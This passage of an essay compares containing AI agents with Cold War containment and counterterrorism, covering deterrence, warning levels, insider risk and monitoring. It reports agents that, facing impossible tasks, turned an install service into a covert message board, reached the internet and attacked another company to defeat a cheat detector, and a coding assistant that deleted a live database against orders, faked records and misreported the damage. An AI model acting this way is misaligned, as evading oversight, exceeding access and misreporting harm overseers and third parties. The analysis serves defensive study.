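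Kennan himself considered only five centres of industrial power vital, according to Heer's *Kennan in the 21st Century*: the United States, Britain, western Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union. He could accept losses elsewhere, including mainland China, as long as the first four stayed out of Soviet control.

Historians call this strongpoint defence, a term from Gaddis's work. Its opposite is perimeter defence, which treats a loss anywhere along the line as dangerous. The United States moved towards perimeter defence in 1950, shortly after the communists took China and the Soviets tested a nuclear weapon. The shift came with NSC-68, a secret policy paper by a committee under Paul Nitze. Dickinson College's *NSC-68 (1950)* summarises the policy as perimeter defence plus a military build-up. The Vandenberg Coalition (2026) reports that the committee wanted to raise defence spending from roughly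 $13 billion a year to as much as $50 billion.

A strongpoint defence is cheaper, but the defenders have to know in advance what is vital. South Korea looked peripheral until the North invaded it. A perimeter defence avoids that mistake, but it is very expensive and lets the opponent choose where to fight. Gaddis thinks this happened in Vietnam, where the Americans would neither escalate nor leave.

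Companies that run AI agents have to make a similar choice. Suppose a company has 1,000 hours for security work and 200 internal services. It can spend five hours on each service, or 200 hours on each of the five that hold payroll, customer records and other valuable data. The second plan protects that data better but leaves no time for the other 195 services, and agents may find a use for one of them. The service that OpenAI's agents used to install software was not an obvious target, but they turned it into a message board and a route to the internet. A list of strongpoints for AI therefore has to include services that connect systems as well as those that hold valuable data.

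### The Sino-Soviet split

During the first half of the Cold War, many American officials saw the Soviet Union and China as one communist bloc. Song (2018), in *American Perceptions of Sino-Soviet Relations*, asks why they took so long to notice the two countries' growing quarrel, which was public by the early 1960s.

Kennan recognised the divisions among communists better than most. Heer credits him with judging correctly that Moscow would never control Beijing, and quotes him calling the split "the greatest single measure of containment that could be conceived". Communism independent of Moscow was known as *Titoism*, after the Yugoslav leader who broke with Stalin in 1948. *The Two Faces of American Diplomacy*, a review of Gaddis's work, explains that Kennan saw it as a sign of things to come. He was even willing to tolerate some new communist governments, because he expected rival centres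 to break up the Soviet empire. He had seen this less clearly in 1946, when his telegram listed both the Yugoslav government and the Chinese communists among the groups willing to serve Soviet purposes.

The Sino-Soviet split is a reason not to assume that all copies of a model belong to one adversary. Moscow and Beijing shared a doctrine, as instances share weights, and still wanted different things. But the two governments also had separate territories, armies and histories to quarrel about, while a thousand instances started from the same template and instructions have much less to divide them.

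The Sino-Soviet split also did not make China harmless, since China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964. A division among adversaries helps their opponent only if the opponent notices it. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but this did not help the company because it was not monitoring their reasoning at the time.

### Suleyman's uncontrolled technology

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, made "containment" the central term of *The Coming Wave* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Bhaskar. He means the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage of its development or use. He applies the term to AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. His proposals include safety research, outside audits, treaties, and control of choke points such as the supply of advanced chips.

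The adversary here is the tendency of useful inventions to spread. Companies develop them for profit, governments because they fear their rivals, and researchers out of curiosity. Suleyman observes that attempts to hold back a technology have usually failed, with nuclear weapons as a partial exception.

Kennan's policy loses most of its effectiveness against such an adversary. A decision in Moscow could halt Soviet pressure on a whole front, whereas a company that stops developing AI leaves its competitors free to continue. Kennan could also hope that containment would get easier over time, but a technology gets harder to contain as it gets cheaper. If the cost of building a system with some dangerous ability halves every year, a project that costs $100 million today would cost about $98,000 in ten years, which many criminals could afford. Anyone trying to contain the technology would have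 to keep strengthening the controls just to keep them equally effective.

Suleyman does share one of Kennan's worries. He fears that the surveillance needed to stop every misuse could produce a dystopia, and he looks for a narrow path between unchecked misuse and that outcome. Kennan ended his telegram by warning Americans against becoming like the people they were trying to cope with.

### Deterring governments from building superintelligence

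AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, draw more directly on Cold War thinking in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). The paper names three threats: rival states, rogue actors such as terrorists, and AI systems that slip out of human control.

To deter rival states, "Superintelligence Strategy" proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It is modelled on mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would destroy it in return. A country that tries to build superintelligence first would endanger every country if it lost control of the system, and would have its rivals at its mercy if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, with anything from a cyberattack on the training run to a missile strike on the data centre. A government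 that expects this should be deterred from trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers. They want these powers to make it more stable by clearly communicating the steps of escalation, being open about their data centres, and building them far from cities.

The proposal relies on non-proliferation to keep the means of attack away from terrorists. Governments would track AI chips as they track uranium, developers would protect their model weights from theft, and companies would block malicious use of their models. The proposal also lists uncontrolled AI as a danger, but its threat of sabotage is directed at the government that might build such an AI, not at the AI itself.

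### How certain must the sabotage be?

MAIM differs from its nuclear model in the size of the punishment. Let *G* be what a government expects to gain by winning the race, *L* what it loses if rivals wreck its project, and *s* the probability that they notice the project and wreck it in time. If holding back costs nothing, racing pays when

(1 − *s*) × *G* > *s* × *L*

and the threat works only if *s* is greater than *G* / (*G* + *L*).

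In a nuclear war, a country's losses include its own cities. If the loss, *L*, is 100 times the gain, *G*, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter its government. A wrecked data centre is a small loss compared with what superintelligence might be worth. If *G* is ten times *L*, the government is deterred only if it believes that sabotage would succeed more than 91% of the time.

Fear of a rival raises the required probability. It reaches about 95% if the government thinks that another country will win unless it gets there first, and that it would lose as much from that as it would gain from winning. MAIM's defenders can answer that nobody needs to fear a rival's victory if the rival faces the same threat. That is true as long as everyone believes in the threat, so the arrangement depends heavily on shared expectations.

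In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi doubts that governments would have those expectations. Each would have to believe that a rival takes superintelligence seriously, would act against an attempt to build it, and would either succeed in stopping it or start a total war. He notes that North Korea built nuclear weapons after correctly guessing that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues' own examples of preventive thinking support him. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed striking the Soviet Union before it grew too strong, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but neither plan was carried out and both countries built nuclear weapons.

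Thezvi also doubts that sabotage would gain more than a few months, since developers presumably keep backups. In a close race, though, a few months could matter. Zweibelson (2026), in the Marine Corps University Press article *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that an American lead of three to six months over China might be too short to be of much use. A Chinese attack that delayed the American project by six months would erase that lead and put China in front. China would then have to expect similar attacks, so the sabotage might have to continue for as long as the race did.

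### Copies, fast progress and opponents who cannot be threatened

A nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and easy to count. Model weights are easy to copy, and inspectors cannot establish that no other copies exist.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that chips can serve as the equivalent of uranium, because training an advanced model takes large numbers of them. Zweibelson similarly argues that although AI projects do not give off radiation, for now they need conspicuous amounts of hardware and electricity, as well as rare specialists. This reply is fairly strong for a model that has not yet been trained. It is much weaker for a finished one, because running a model usually takes far less hardware than training it, and bombing the data centre would not help if the weights were already elsewhere.

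Deterrence also needs an opponent that has something to lose and will back down to keep it. Governments usually meet this condition, but an AI agent may not. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents' belief that the scorer would fail cheats gave them a reason to attack the system that would detect the cheating, and did not make them work honestly or give up.

People respond to threats this way too, which is why governments hide weapons programmes. But a government can also negotiate, and its rivals can offer it something in return for stopping. OpenAI's agents had no approved way to report that their task was impossible and still pass.

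Speed is another difficulty. Kennan thought in terms of decades, and the nuclear powers had years to learn each other's limits. Even so, they came close to war over Cuba in 1962, 17 years after the first bombs. Zweibelson thinks AI might go from human level to superintelligence in less than a year. If so, governments may have no time to agree on what counts as a forbidden project, let alone test whether a rival means what it says. Hendrycks and colleagues are trying to avoid this by settling the rules early with their escalation steps, but early rules may describe the wrong technology. A limit on giant data centres, for example, would help little if developers learned to spread training across many small ones.

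### Does a security strategy crowd out cooperation?

A country that expects missile strikes may bury its data centres, hide its projects or place them in cities, all of which make inspection harder. Kennan saw a similar danger. Heer quotes his complaint from the 1970s that false images of conflict and enmity "tend to be self-fulfilling", because preparing for a war thought inevitable helps to bring it about.

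Hendrycks and colleagues can fairly reply that their plan includes cooperation. All governments have an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, and openness about data centres would reassure rivals as well as expose cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties even while they aimed nuclear missiles at each other.

The problem is that one policy may have two targets. Chip controls can keep hardware from terrorists, but the United States can also use them to slow China down, and Hendrycks and colleagues want America to compete as well as cooperate. Heer notes that Washington denies trying to contain China, while Beijing firmly believes that it is. Chinese officials therefore have reason to doubt that chip tracking is only about terrorists. Starting with measures that give neither side an advantage, such as a hotline for reporting an escaped system,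 would probably be easier.

### Can any conventional strategy work?

Zweibelson would consider much of this debate out of date. He argues that artificial general intelligence, which he uses to mean AI far beyond human ability, "cannot be contained or managed using conventional strategic or military frameworks". Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does what its designers built it to do, an AI of this kind could change its purpose, hide the change and turn on its owners. It might win a "phantasmal war", in which it distorts people's shared sense of reality so thoroughly that they do not know they have lost.

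Kennan's assumptions fit such an adversary badly. It might have a single will and be very patient, but it would improve over time instead of decaying, and it would have little reason to yield to opponents who could not see what it was doing.

However, Zweibelson calls conventional thinking irrelevant to only one of the three conflicts he describes, the one between humans and the AI itself. The other two are the race to build the AI and the conflict between countries that have it and countries that do not. He allows that conventional thinking may help with the race, for which he recommends sanctions, trade restrictions and "containment policies" on sensitive technology, all of which Nitze would have recognised.

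Even his opening scenario relies on the old idea of pre-emption. An American AI takes control of the country's defences, and a Chinese AI concludes that it is about to be attacked and strikes first. Cold War strategists worried constantly about this kind of attack and invented hotlines and second-strike forces to prevent it. Those remedies might fail against fast machines, but the framework still explains the danger well.

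The phantasmal war is harder to assess. If people cannot notice that they are losing, no observation could count against the theory, and no defence could be shown to work. Great intelligence also does not guarantee that an AI could deceive a whole society in this way. Persuading one official is easier than deceiving millions of people who can talk to one another. Zweibelson is right that people should not rely on deterring a superintelligence that they cannot understand. They could still limit its hardware, network connections and permissions, since those limits do not depend on what the AI fears.

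### What carries over to sandboxes and rival developers

Gaddis has warned against copying containment, since some parts of the strategy will transfer less well than others. In a review of *Strategies of Containment*, Dryden considers this warning the greatest strength of Gaddis's book. The warning also applies to AI, because a model in a sandbox and a rival developer resemble the Soviet Union in different ways.

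| Part of Cold War strategy | Model in a sandbox | Rival developer |
|---|---|---|
| Defending selected strongpoints | Transfers well, if the list includes connecting services | Transfers partly, through chips and weights |
| Looking for divisions among adversaries | Useful as a warning, but copies may have little to divide them | Transfers well, since companies and governments have separate interests |
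| Deterrence by threat | Unreliable, and may encourage attacks on the monitor | Possible, if detection is likely and the leaders believe the threat |
| Negotiated limits and inspection | Inspection transfers, but a model's promise is weak evidence | Transfers, though copied weights are hard to verify |
| Waiting for decay | Does not transfer | Does not transfer |

A rival developer is much closer to Kennan's adversary. It has leaders who can reverse a decision and property they do not want to lose. It may well be less patient than the Kremlin, because waiting can lose a company its customers or a government its lead. A developer may also decay, but the danger would remain because a bankrupt company can sell its model weights.

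Time therefore can't be expected to solve the problem in either case. Gaddis attributes part of the West's success to luck with its opponent, since Soviet brutality and incompetence drove other countries towards the American side. The Soviet Union had to force its rule on much of eastern Europe, whereas AI companies sell something people want, and customers pay to give AI agents access to their files.

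## Is containing AI like a counterterrorism campaign?

A group of AI agents spread across rented servers would have no capital city to threaten and no leader to contact, so in some ways it would resemble a terrorist network more than the Soviet Union. Writers on AI have borrowed several methods from counterterrorism and related security work, but they more often make parts of the comparison than argue for it in full.

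One of the fuller versions is *What The White House Cyber Strategy Misses*, an opinion article by Dugan, an independent AI researcher. He objects that American cyber strategy relies on deterrence, which he thinks will fail against an enemy that nobody can reason or bargain with. A government can stop, sanction or kill the person who releases self-copying agents, but the agents will carry on without him. Dugan wants the United States to spend $50 billion a year on a unit that would test AI models before they get near critical infrastructure. He mentions guerrilla warfare but not terrorism, although the enemy he describes has much in common with the one American officials described after 2001.

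Other writers borrow one counterterrorism method at a time, such as warning levels, precautions against disloyal employees, or a way of planning airport patrols. Terrorists who use AI are a different subject, because there the adversary is a person and the AI is a tool. Hendrycks and colleagues address that subject when they worry about putting AI hackers and virologists in the hands of rogue actors.

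### Who has to be lucky only once?

In October 1984 the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed the Brighton hotel where British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was staying. She survived, and the IRA said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always.

The comparison with AI is strongest here. A developer may have to keep thousands of agents from doing something disastrous, and the job never ends because new models keep arriving. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the American think tank CNAS, describes a similar imbalance in cyberspace, where defenders have to protect vast systems but an attacker needs to succeed only once.

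*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists as an advantage for attackers that they need to succeed only once, and as an advantage for defenders that attackers have to get through every defence. Both can be true, depending on the number of attempts. Suppose an agent needs five steps to copy a model's weights out of a company, and at each step there is a 30% chance that somebody notices and stops it. If the steps are independent, one attempt succeeds with probability 0.7^5, or about 17%, so the agent will probably fail. But if it makes 50 independent attempts, about eight succeed on average, and the chance that all of them fail is only about one in 10,000.

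The IRA's remark therefore applies to a long series of attempts. The company can still greatly improve its odds, because better detection helps at every step. If the company raises the chance of detection at each step from 30% to 60%, a single attempt succeeds about 1% of the time, and the chance that all 50 fail rises to about 60%.

A successful attack may not achieve the attacker's goal. The Brighton bomb killed five people and might have killed the prime minister, but even her death would not have given the IRA the united Ireland it was fighting for. Similarly, an agent that escapes a sandbox may have achieved very little. A single success is enough when nobody can undo it, as when a model's weights reach the public internet. After most other failures, a fast response can still prevent most of the harm.

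*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* also notes that defenders determine the digital terrain and can observe their own networks. These advantages are unusually large for an AI developer because it chooses every machine its agents run on. The police, by contrast, had to look for the IRA in streets and houses they did not control. The developer loses most of these advantages if an agent escapes to somebody else's servers.

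### Seven warning signs and five levels

Counterterrorism relies heavily on spotting attacks before they happen. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, propose doing the same for AI. Their method is "indications and warning", which American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate events such as missile launches and troop deployments.

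The method separates indicators from indications. An indicator is something analysts decide in advance to watch for, such as troop trains heading for a border. An indication is evidence that it is happening, such as a photograph of the trains. Officials can then prepare a response to each indication before they need it.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators for AI:

- Scheming: pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to comply.
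- Manipulation: exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight.
- Deception: creating false beliefs in people, including by leaving things out.
- Self-preservation: avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- Unauthorised resource acquisition: obtaining access, computing power or human help beyond what the system's permissions allow.
- Goal misgeneralisation: competently pursuing the wrong goal in a situation that training did not cover.
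- Model and behaviour drift: gradually losing aligned behaviour after release.

They combine the indications into five warning levels above a baseline of zero. The scale is partly modelled on the British terrorism threat level, which runs from Low to Critical and helps security staff decide how much protection they need.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, Baseline | No indications, even in research |
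| 1, Low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, High | Consistent patterns across different uses, or two indicators together in one system |
| 4, Severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, Emergency | Controls have failed, corrections do not work, and the harm is large |

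According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), the main difference between Levels 3 and 4 is that people can still reverse the situation at Level 3 but may be losing that ability at Level 4.

The British threat level forecasts how likely an attack is, while most of this scale records what has already happened. The scale is therefore easier to check but less useful as a warning.

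The boundaries are also hard to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told the user that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. The case showed these three indicators along with concealment and measurable harm, which are all signs of Level 4, but the researchers also describe it as isolated and quickly contained. They don't make clear whether Level 4 requires every sign in its description. If it doesn't, a single accident could put the world at Level 4. They take no position on the current level.

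The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is also hard to classify, because it came from a test, which suggests Level 1, but did real damage to another company. A scale that treats tests as safer than real use will underrate tests connected to the outside world.

Some indicators are also too broad. In a clear case of goal misgeneralisation, researchers trained an agent on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to the middle, the agent ran past it to the end. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also put insecure code in this category, citing research that found security flaws in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Human programmers write insecure code too, and if ordinary bugs count as signs of losing control, those signs will always be present.

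A warning sign for a rare event can be wrong most of the time, even if it is well chosen. Suppose one agent in 10,000 will cause a serious incident, 90% of those agents show a warning sign first, and 1% of harmless agents show it too. Among a million agents, the sign appears in 90 dangerous ones and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than one warning in 100 is correct. Police looking for future terrorists have the same problem, and they may question or watch innocent people for years because of false alarms, whereas a company can pause 10,000 agents and restart them after losing an afternoon's work.

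Terrorists usually want publicity, so even a failed attack reveals something about the group. A misaligned AI might wait quietly until it was confident of winning. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons to expect earlier attempts. An AI that expects its developers to delete it may act even if it is likely to fail. An AI may also want something much smaller than world domination, or overestimate its chances. These reasons are plausible, but in each case the warning would come from an impatient or mistaken system, and such systems are probably not the most dangerous ones.

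Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control may happen in ways nobody thought to watch for. They add that a system may already be in wide use by Level 4 and that AI may act too quickly for people to respond. Warning levels are therefore most useful for slow problems that many people can observe. They cannot replace a sandbox that works without anyone reading a report.

### The disloyal employee

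AI can also be compared to an insider, someone who already has authorized access. *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover*, which surveys possible analogies from safety and security, calls insider threats the closest match. This comparison fits ordinary AI agents better than the terrorist one does, because a coding agent works with a login the company gave it.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, apply the idea to the US government. They define an insider by authorised access and actions that can damage national security. An insider need not be malicious, since the official definition covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". Their human examples include the spy Robert Hanssen and a network engineer in San Francisco who denied others administrative control over parts of the city's network.

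Pistillo and colleagues report that the US Department of War runs AI models on classified networks and that GenAI.mil, a military AI platform, has had more than 1.3 million users. But most of the government's rules define an insider as a person, so its programmes for detecting insider threats may not cover AI. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models under the conditions in which officials will use them, monitoring them continuously, and deciding in advance which behaviour will result in a model losing its access.

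Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from human staff. That is reasonable when applied to damage, because a leaked file does the same harm whoever leaks it. The comparison is less accurate for likelihood, since much of the evidence comes from experiments, and Pistillo and colleagues say that models may not behave the same way in real use. The remedies also differ, and some of the differences favour the employer.

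Kelly (2025), in *Control & Computer Security*, drew on his time as an FBI agent to explain one of these differences. Adversarial testing, in which testers play the attacker, works well on computer systems, but using it on people raises problems of entrapment and constitutional rights. An employer who left cash on every desk to see who took it would lose staff and face lawsuits. A developer, by contrast, can offer the same temptation to a thousand copies of a model, change one detail and try again.

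*Comparing risk from internally deployed AI* points out that human insiders get few chances to learn a company's defences by trial and error, because the company can fire them or have them arrested when it catches them. It contrasts insiders with outsiders, using Facebook's engineers and users as an example. Facebook has a huge number of users, but each can do only a few things, so fixed rules in the software can protect everyone's messages. Its engineers need much broader access, so the company relies on colleagues to review their code and approve sensitive commands.

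AI agents combine the difficulties of guarding against insiders and outsiders. Like insiders, they need broad access to do engineering work, and like outsiders, they may outnumber the staff. Suppose one reviewer can check 50 changes a day, and each engineer or agent submits five. Ten engineers would need one reviewer, while 1,000 agents would need 100. The company could treat its agents as outsiders and give them only a few safe commands, but *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI* says agents probably could not do the work that way.

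A reader's comment on *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI* argues that a company can dismiss one of 100 human developers for doing something bad and keep the other 99, but if one of 100 identical agents does the same, any remedy has to apply to all 100. The company may then lose its whole workforce for a week, which gives managers a strong reason to call the incident a fluke. The commenter expects this to push companies towards agents with more specialised roles. That would limit the damage from one misused login, but agents that run on the same weights would still share their flaws.

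The study of human insiders also offers less guidance than one might hope. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts precautions into vetting before the employer grants access, monitoring afterwards, and foundations such as good management. It recommends the same structure for AI but acknowledges that many personnel security practices have little solid evidence behind them, and that practitioners struggle to find valid signs that a person is becoming a risk. *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover* similarly complains that evaluation seems to consist of checklists, common sense and some testing.

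### Where to send the patrol

One branch of counterterrorism, adversarial risk analysis, uses game theory to plan security against an opponent who knows the plan. *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover* gives the example of Los Angeles airport, which apparently assigned its security resources partly at random.

Suppose an airport has one patrol and two terminals. An attack on terminal A would do three units of harm, an attack on terminal B would do one, and the patrol stops any attack where it happens to be. If the patrol always guards A, the attackers go to B and do one unit of harm. If it tosses a coin each day, they go to A and do 3 × ½ = 1.5 units on average. The best plan makes the expected harm equal at both terminals. If *q* is the probability that the patrol guards A,

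3 × (1 − *q*) = 1 × *q*

so *q* = ¾, and the expected harm is 0.75 units whichever terminal the attackers choose.

This result is attractive for AI because it doesn't depend on what the attackers want. A company could use it to decide which of its agents' changes to review, even if it didn't know whether the agents were careless or hostile. But it requires a complete list of targets. If the planners forget a third terminal, where an attack would do two units of harm, attackers can do that harm with no risk of meeting the patrol. The planners must also know how much harm each attack would do and how often the patrol would stop it.

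Coast guards know roughly how far a patrol boat can see and how fast it can travel. *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover* describes the method as somewhat less suitable for AI, because people know less about the adversary's abilities and strategies. The method probably works best for routine decisions, such as choosing which of 5,000 similar code changes to read.

### A war against whom?

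The United States had trouble defining its enemy in counterterrorism, even though that enemy was human. In *Bounding the Global War on Terrorism*, published by the US Army War College, Record (2003) complained that the government had named rogue states, weapons proliferators, terrorist organisations and terrorism itself as enemies, then treated them as a single threat. Terrorism alone was hard to define, and a 1988 study had found 109 definitions of it.

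Record's main objection was to grouping al-Qaeda with Saddam Hussein's Iraq. He thought the United States could deter Iraq, whose government had a country to lose, but could not deter al-Qaeda. Treating them alike led to what he considered an unnecessary war and diverted resources from protecting the United States. He wanted the government to distinguish between its enemies again and concentrate on al-Qaeda and its allies.

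The government and others disagreed. A news article on the website of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky reports that Pentagon officials repeated President Bush's view of Iraq as the "central front" in the war on terrorism. In the Los Angeles Times (2004), the defence analyst Loren Thompson conceded that Iraq had diverted attention from that war, but said the invasion was meant to address a potentially more serious threat. His argument is fair in principle, since the most urgent enemy is not always the most dangerous. But inspectors in Iraq never found the weapons stockpiles that American officials had expected.

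"Rogue AI" can become a similar catch-all. The billing company may face an agent that deletes records by mistake, a customer who uses the agent for fraud, and a thief who wants the model's weights. The threat of prison may deter the customer and the thief, but it won't prevent the agent's mistakes. A backup restores the deleted records but doesn't undo the theft of the weights. If the directors treat all three as one danger, they may spend everything on whichever one was in the news.

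Experts also disagreed about whether al-Qaeda itself was one enemy. Record quotes the terrorism expert Daniel Byman, who called it "a global insurgency" that inspired and coordinated other groups. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman later argued that the main threat had moved to small circles of friends who radicalised themselves without orders from above. The historian Bruce Hoffman replied that al-Qaeda's leaders were still planning and directing attacks. The answer affected what governments should do, because arresting al-Qaeda's commanders would do little to stop groups that acted without their orders.

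David Kilcullen, an Australian counterinsurgency adviser, proposed a strategy he called disaggregation. He saw the jihadist movement as many local conflicts joined by a global network, and he wanted governments to cut the links between them so that each became a smaller problem. The strategy did not require governments to defeat every local group.

This idea applies fairly well to AI. Giving agents separate logins and notes makes it harder for a problem that starts with one agent to draw in others. The Hugging Face agents would probably have spent July working alone on their tasks if they had been unable to leave each other messages. But separation can duplicate work, since an agent that can't read another's notes may have to solve the same problem again, and it doesn't address flaws in the weights.

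Breaking up a network can make it harder to watch. Record cites the International Institute for Strategic Studies, which concluded in 2003 that al-Qaeda had lost its bases in Afghanistan and perhaps a third of its leaders, but had become even more decentralised and harder to find. Without its camps, it no longer gathered in places that aircraft could see and bomb. If a company closes the only message board it knows about, its AI agents may likewise move to one it doesn't know about. Police sometimes leave a suspect's telephone line open for this reason. But leaving a board open helps only if somebody reads the messages, understands them and can stop the agents within minutes. OpenAI's staff did not do all of this before the attack in July 2026.

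### Recruits and copies

Terrorist groups usually grow slowly, because each new member has to be persuaded and might be an informer. An AI agent can be copied a thousand times in the time it takes to load its weights onto more machines. This makes attrition an even worse strategy against AI than it was in Vietnam, where, as Record notes, the communists could replace very large losses. Suppose the billing company stops 100 faulty agents an hour and its own software automatically starts 100 more. After a day it has stopped 2,400 agents, and as many are running as when it began.

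In the same example, the company is in a much stronger position than a government fighting insurgents. It owns the software that starts the replacements and can turn it off. It also has records of what the agents did and can retrain the model before starting any more. And it can rerun an agent from a point before the incident, with one sentence of its instructions changed, to see what it does differently, which police can't do with a suspect.

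The company has these powers only while the weights stay on computers it controls. If copies are running elsewhere, the company has to search for hidden copies and consider the last resorts described earlier, and Dugan's description becomes more accurate. Deterrence can still affect a person deciding whether to release the agents, or a hosting company deciding whether to ignore a warning, even though it may not affect the agents themselves. Dugan discusses what happens after the release, when it is too late to deter the person responsible.

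Human groups also have grievances, and governments can sometimes end a conflict by addressing those grievances. Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of RAND studied how terrorist groups had ended and found that most had either joined the political process or lost key members to police and intelligence agencies, while military force had seldom been decisive. Similarly, Record expected intelligence and police work to achieve more than armies against al-Qaeda.

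An AI agent has no homeland to liberate, and one instance's promise would not bind the others. But changing an agent's task is roughly equivalent to removing a grievance. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face partly because they had impossible assignments and no acceptable way to give up. A developer can correct that by editing some instructions, without conceding anything. Politicians can rarely resolve a grievance so easily. However, better instructions would not be enough if an agent had a lasting goal of its own.

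Research on removing terrorist leaders is divided. The political scientist Jenna Jordan found that it often fails to destroy a group, especially an older or larger one. A few years later, Bryan Price found that it does shorten a group's life, although the effect weakens as the group ages. Both findings suggest that acting early helps, because an organisation learns over time to survive without particular people.

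A set of AI agents may never go through the fragile early stage, because any copy that can read a coordinator's notes can take over the coordinator's work. The developer should therefore start with the shared notes or the software that assigns the work, regardless of which agent is giving orders.

### Counting attacks that did not happen

Record observed that the best sign of success against terrorism is fewer attacks, but that nobody can prove what prevented the others. Counting dead or captured terrorists is no better if the group can replace them. Without a defined enemy, a government may not know which attacks to count, so it can always justify another year of the same policy.

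AI companies also have difficulty telling whether containment is working. A year without a serious incident might mean that the sandboxes worked, that the agents never tried anything, or that nobody noticed what they did. The number of agents a company has shut down is no better a measure of success than the number of militants killed in a counterterrorism campaign.

Companies can stage the attack themselves, which governments mostly can't do. If a company runs 300 harmless imitations of an escape attempt and its safeguards stop every one, it can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than 1% of such attempts, because 0.99^300 is about 5%. It can repeat the exercise whenever the model or the safeguards change. But the result applies only to the kinds of attack the company has thought of, and the next real one may be different.

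A company can define what it wants to protect without listing everyone who might threaten it. A narrow list of enemies can miss unexpected threats, which is the best argument for a broad definition of the enemy. Before 2001, a narrow list of threats to the United States might have left out hijacked airliners used as missiles, and before 2026 few AI companies would have listed a service for installing software. The rule "No agent may change the payroll file" is a clear test no matter whether the culprit is a careless agent, a hostile one or a thief with a stolen login. Defining what to protect also gives the company a way to decide how much protection is enough.

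Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that even a 5% probability of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a security priority. That may well be true, but it doesn't establish when to stop adding security measures. Record warned of a "hopeless quest for absolute security", in which every remaining risk justifies further measures. If a measure costs $10 million and reduces the probability of a $1 billion loss from 5% to 4.9%, it prevents $1 million of expected harm, and the money would do more good elsewhere. The calculation is much harder for an irreversible catastrophe, because nobody can put a reliable price on it.

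The search for a hidden enemy can also expand surveillance. Monitoring an AI agent can expose people's private information, because its records may contain a customer's medical questions or an employee's complaints about the boss. This risk is easy to miss because the agent belongs to the company and people do not normally think of software as having a private life. The company can reduce the problem by letting software read most of the records, limiting which staff can see them, and deleting them after a fixed period. But deletion can also remove evidence of incidents that no one has noticed yet. Anthropic found an incident from January 2026 only by going back to old sessions in September.

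Dugan rejects the idea that people must hand their data to large technology companies to be safe. For models that people run on their own computers, he proposes a small program, similar to antivirus software, that would run on the same computer and raise an alarm if somebody had tampered with the model. This would protect privacy better than a central log, but it would help only people who wanted to use it. Somebody deliberately sheltering an escaped model would not install it, and a government determined to find every copy would have to search private computers, most of which would not contain one.
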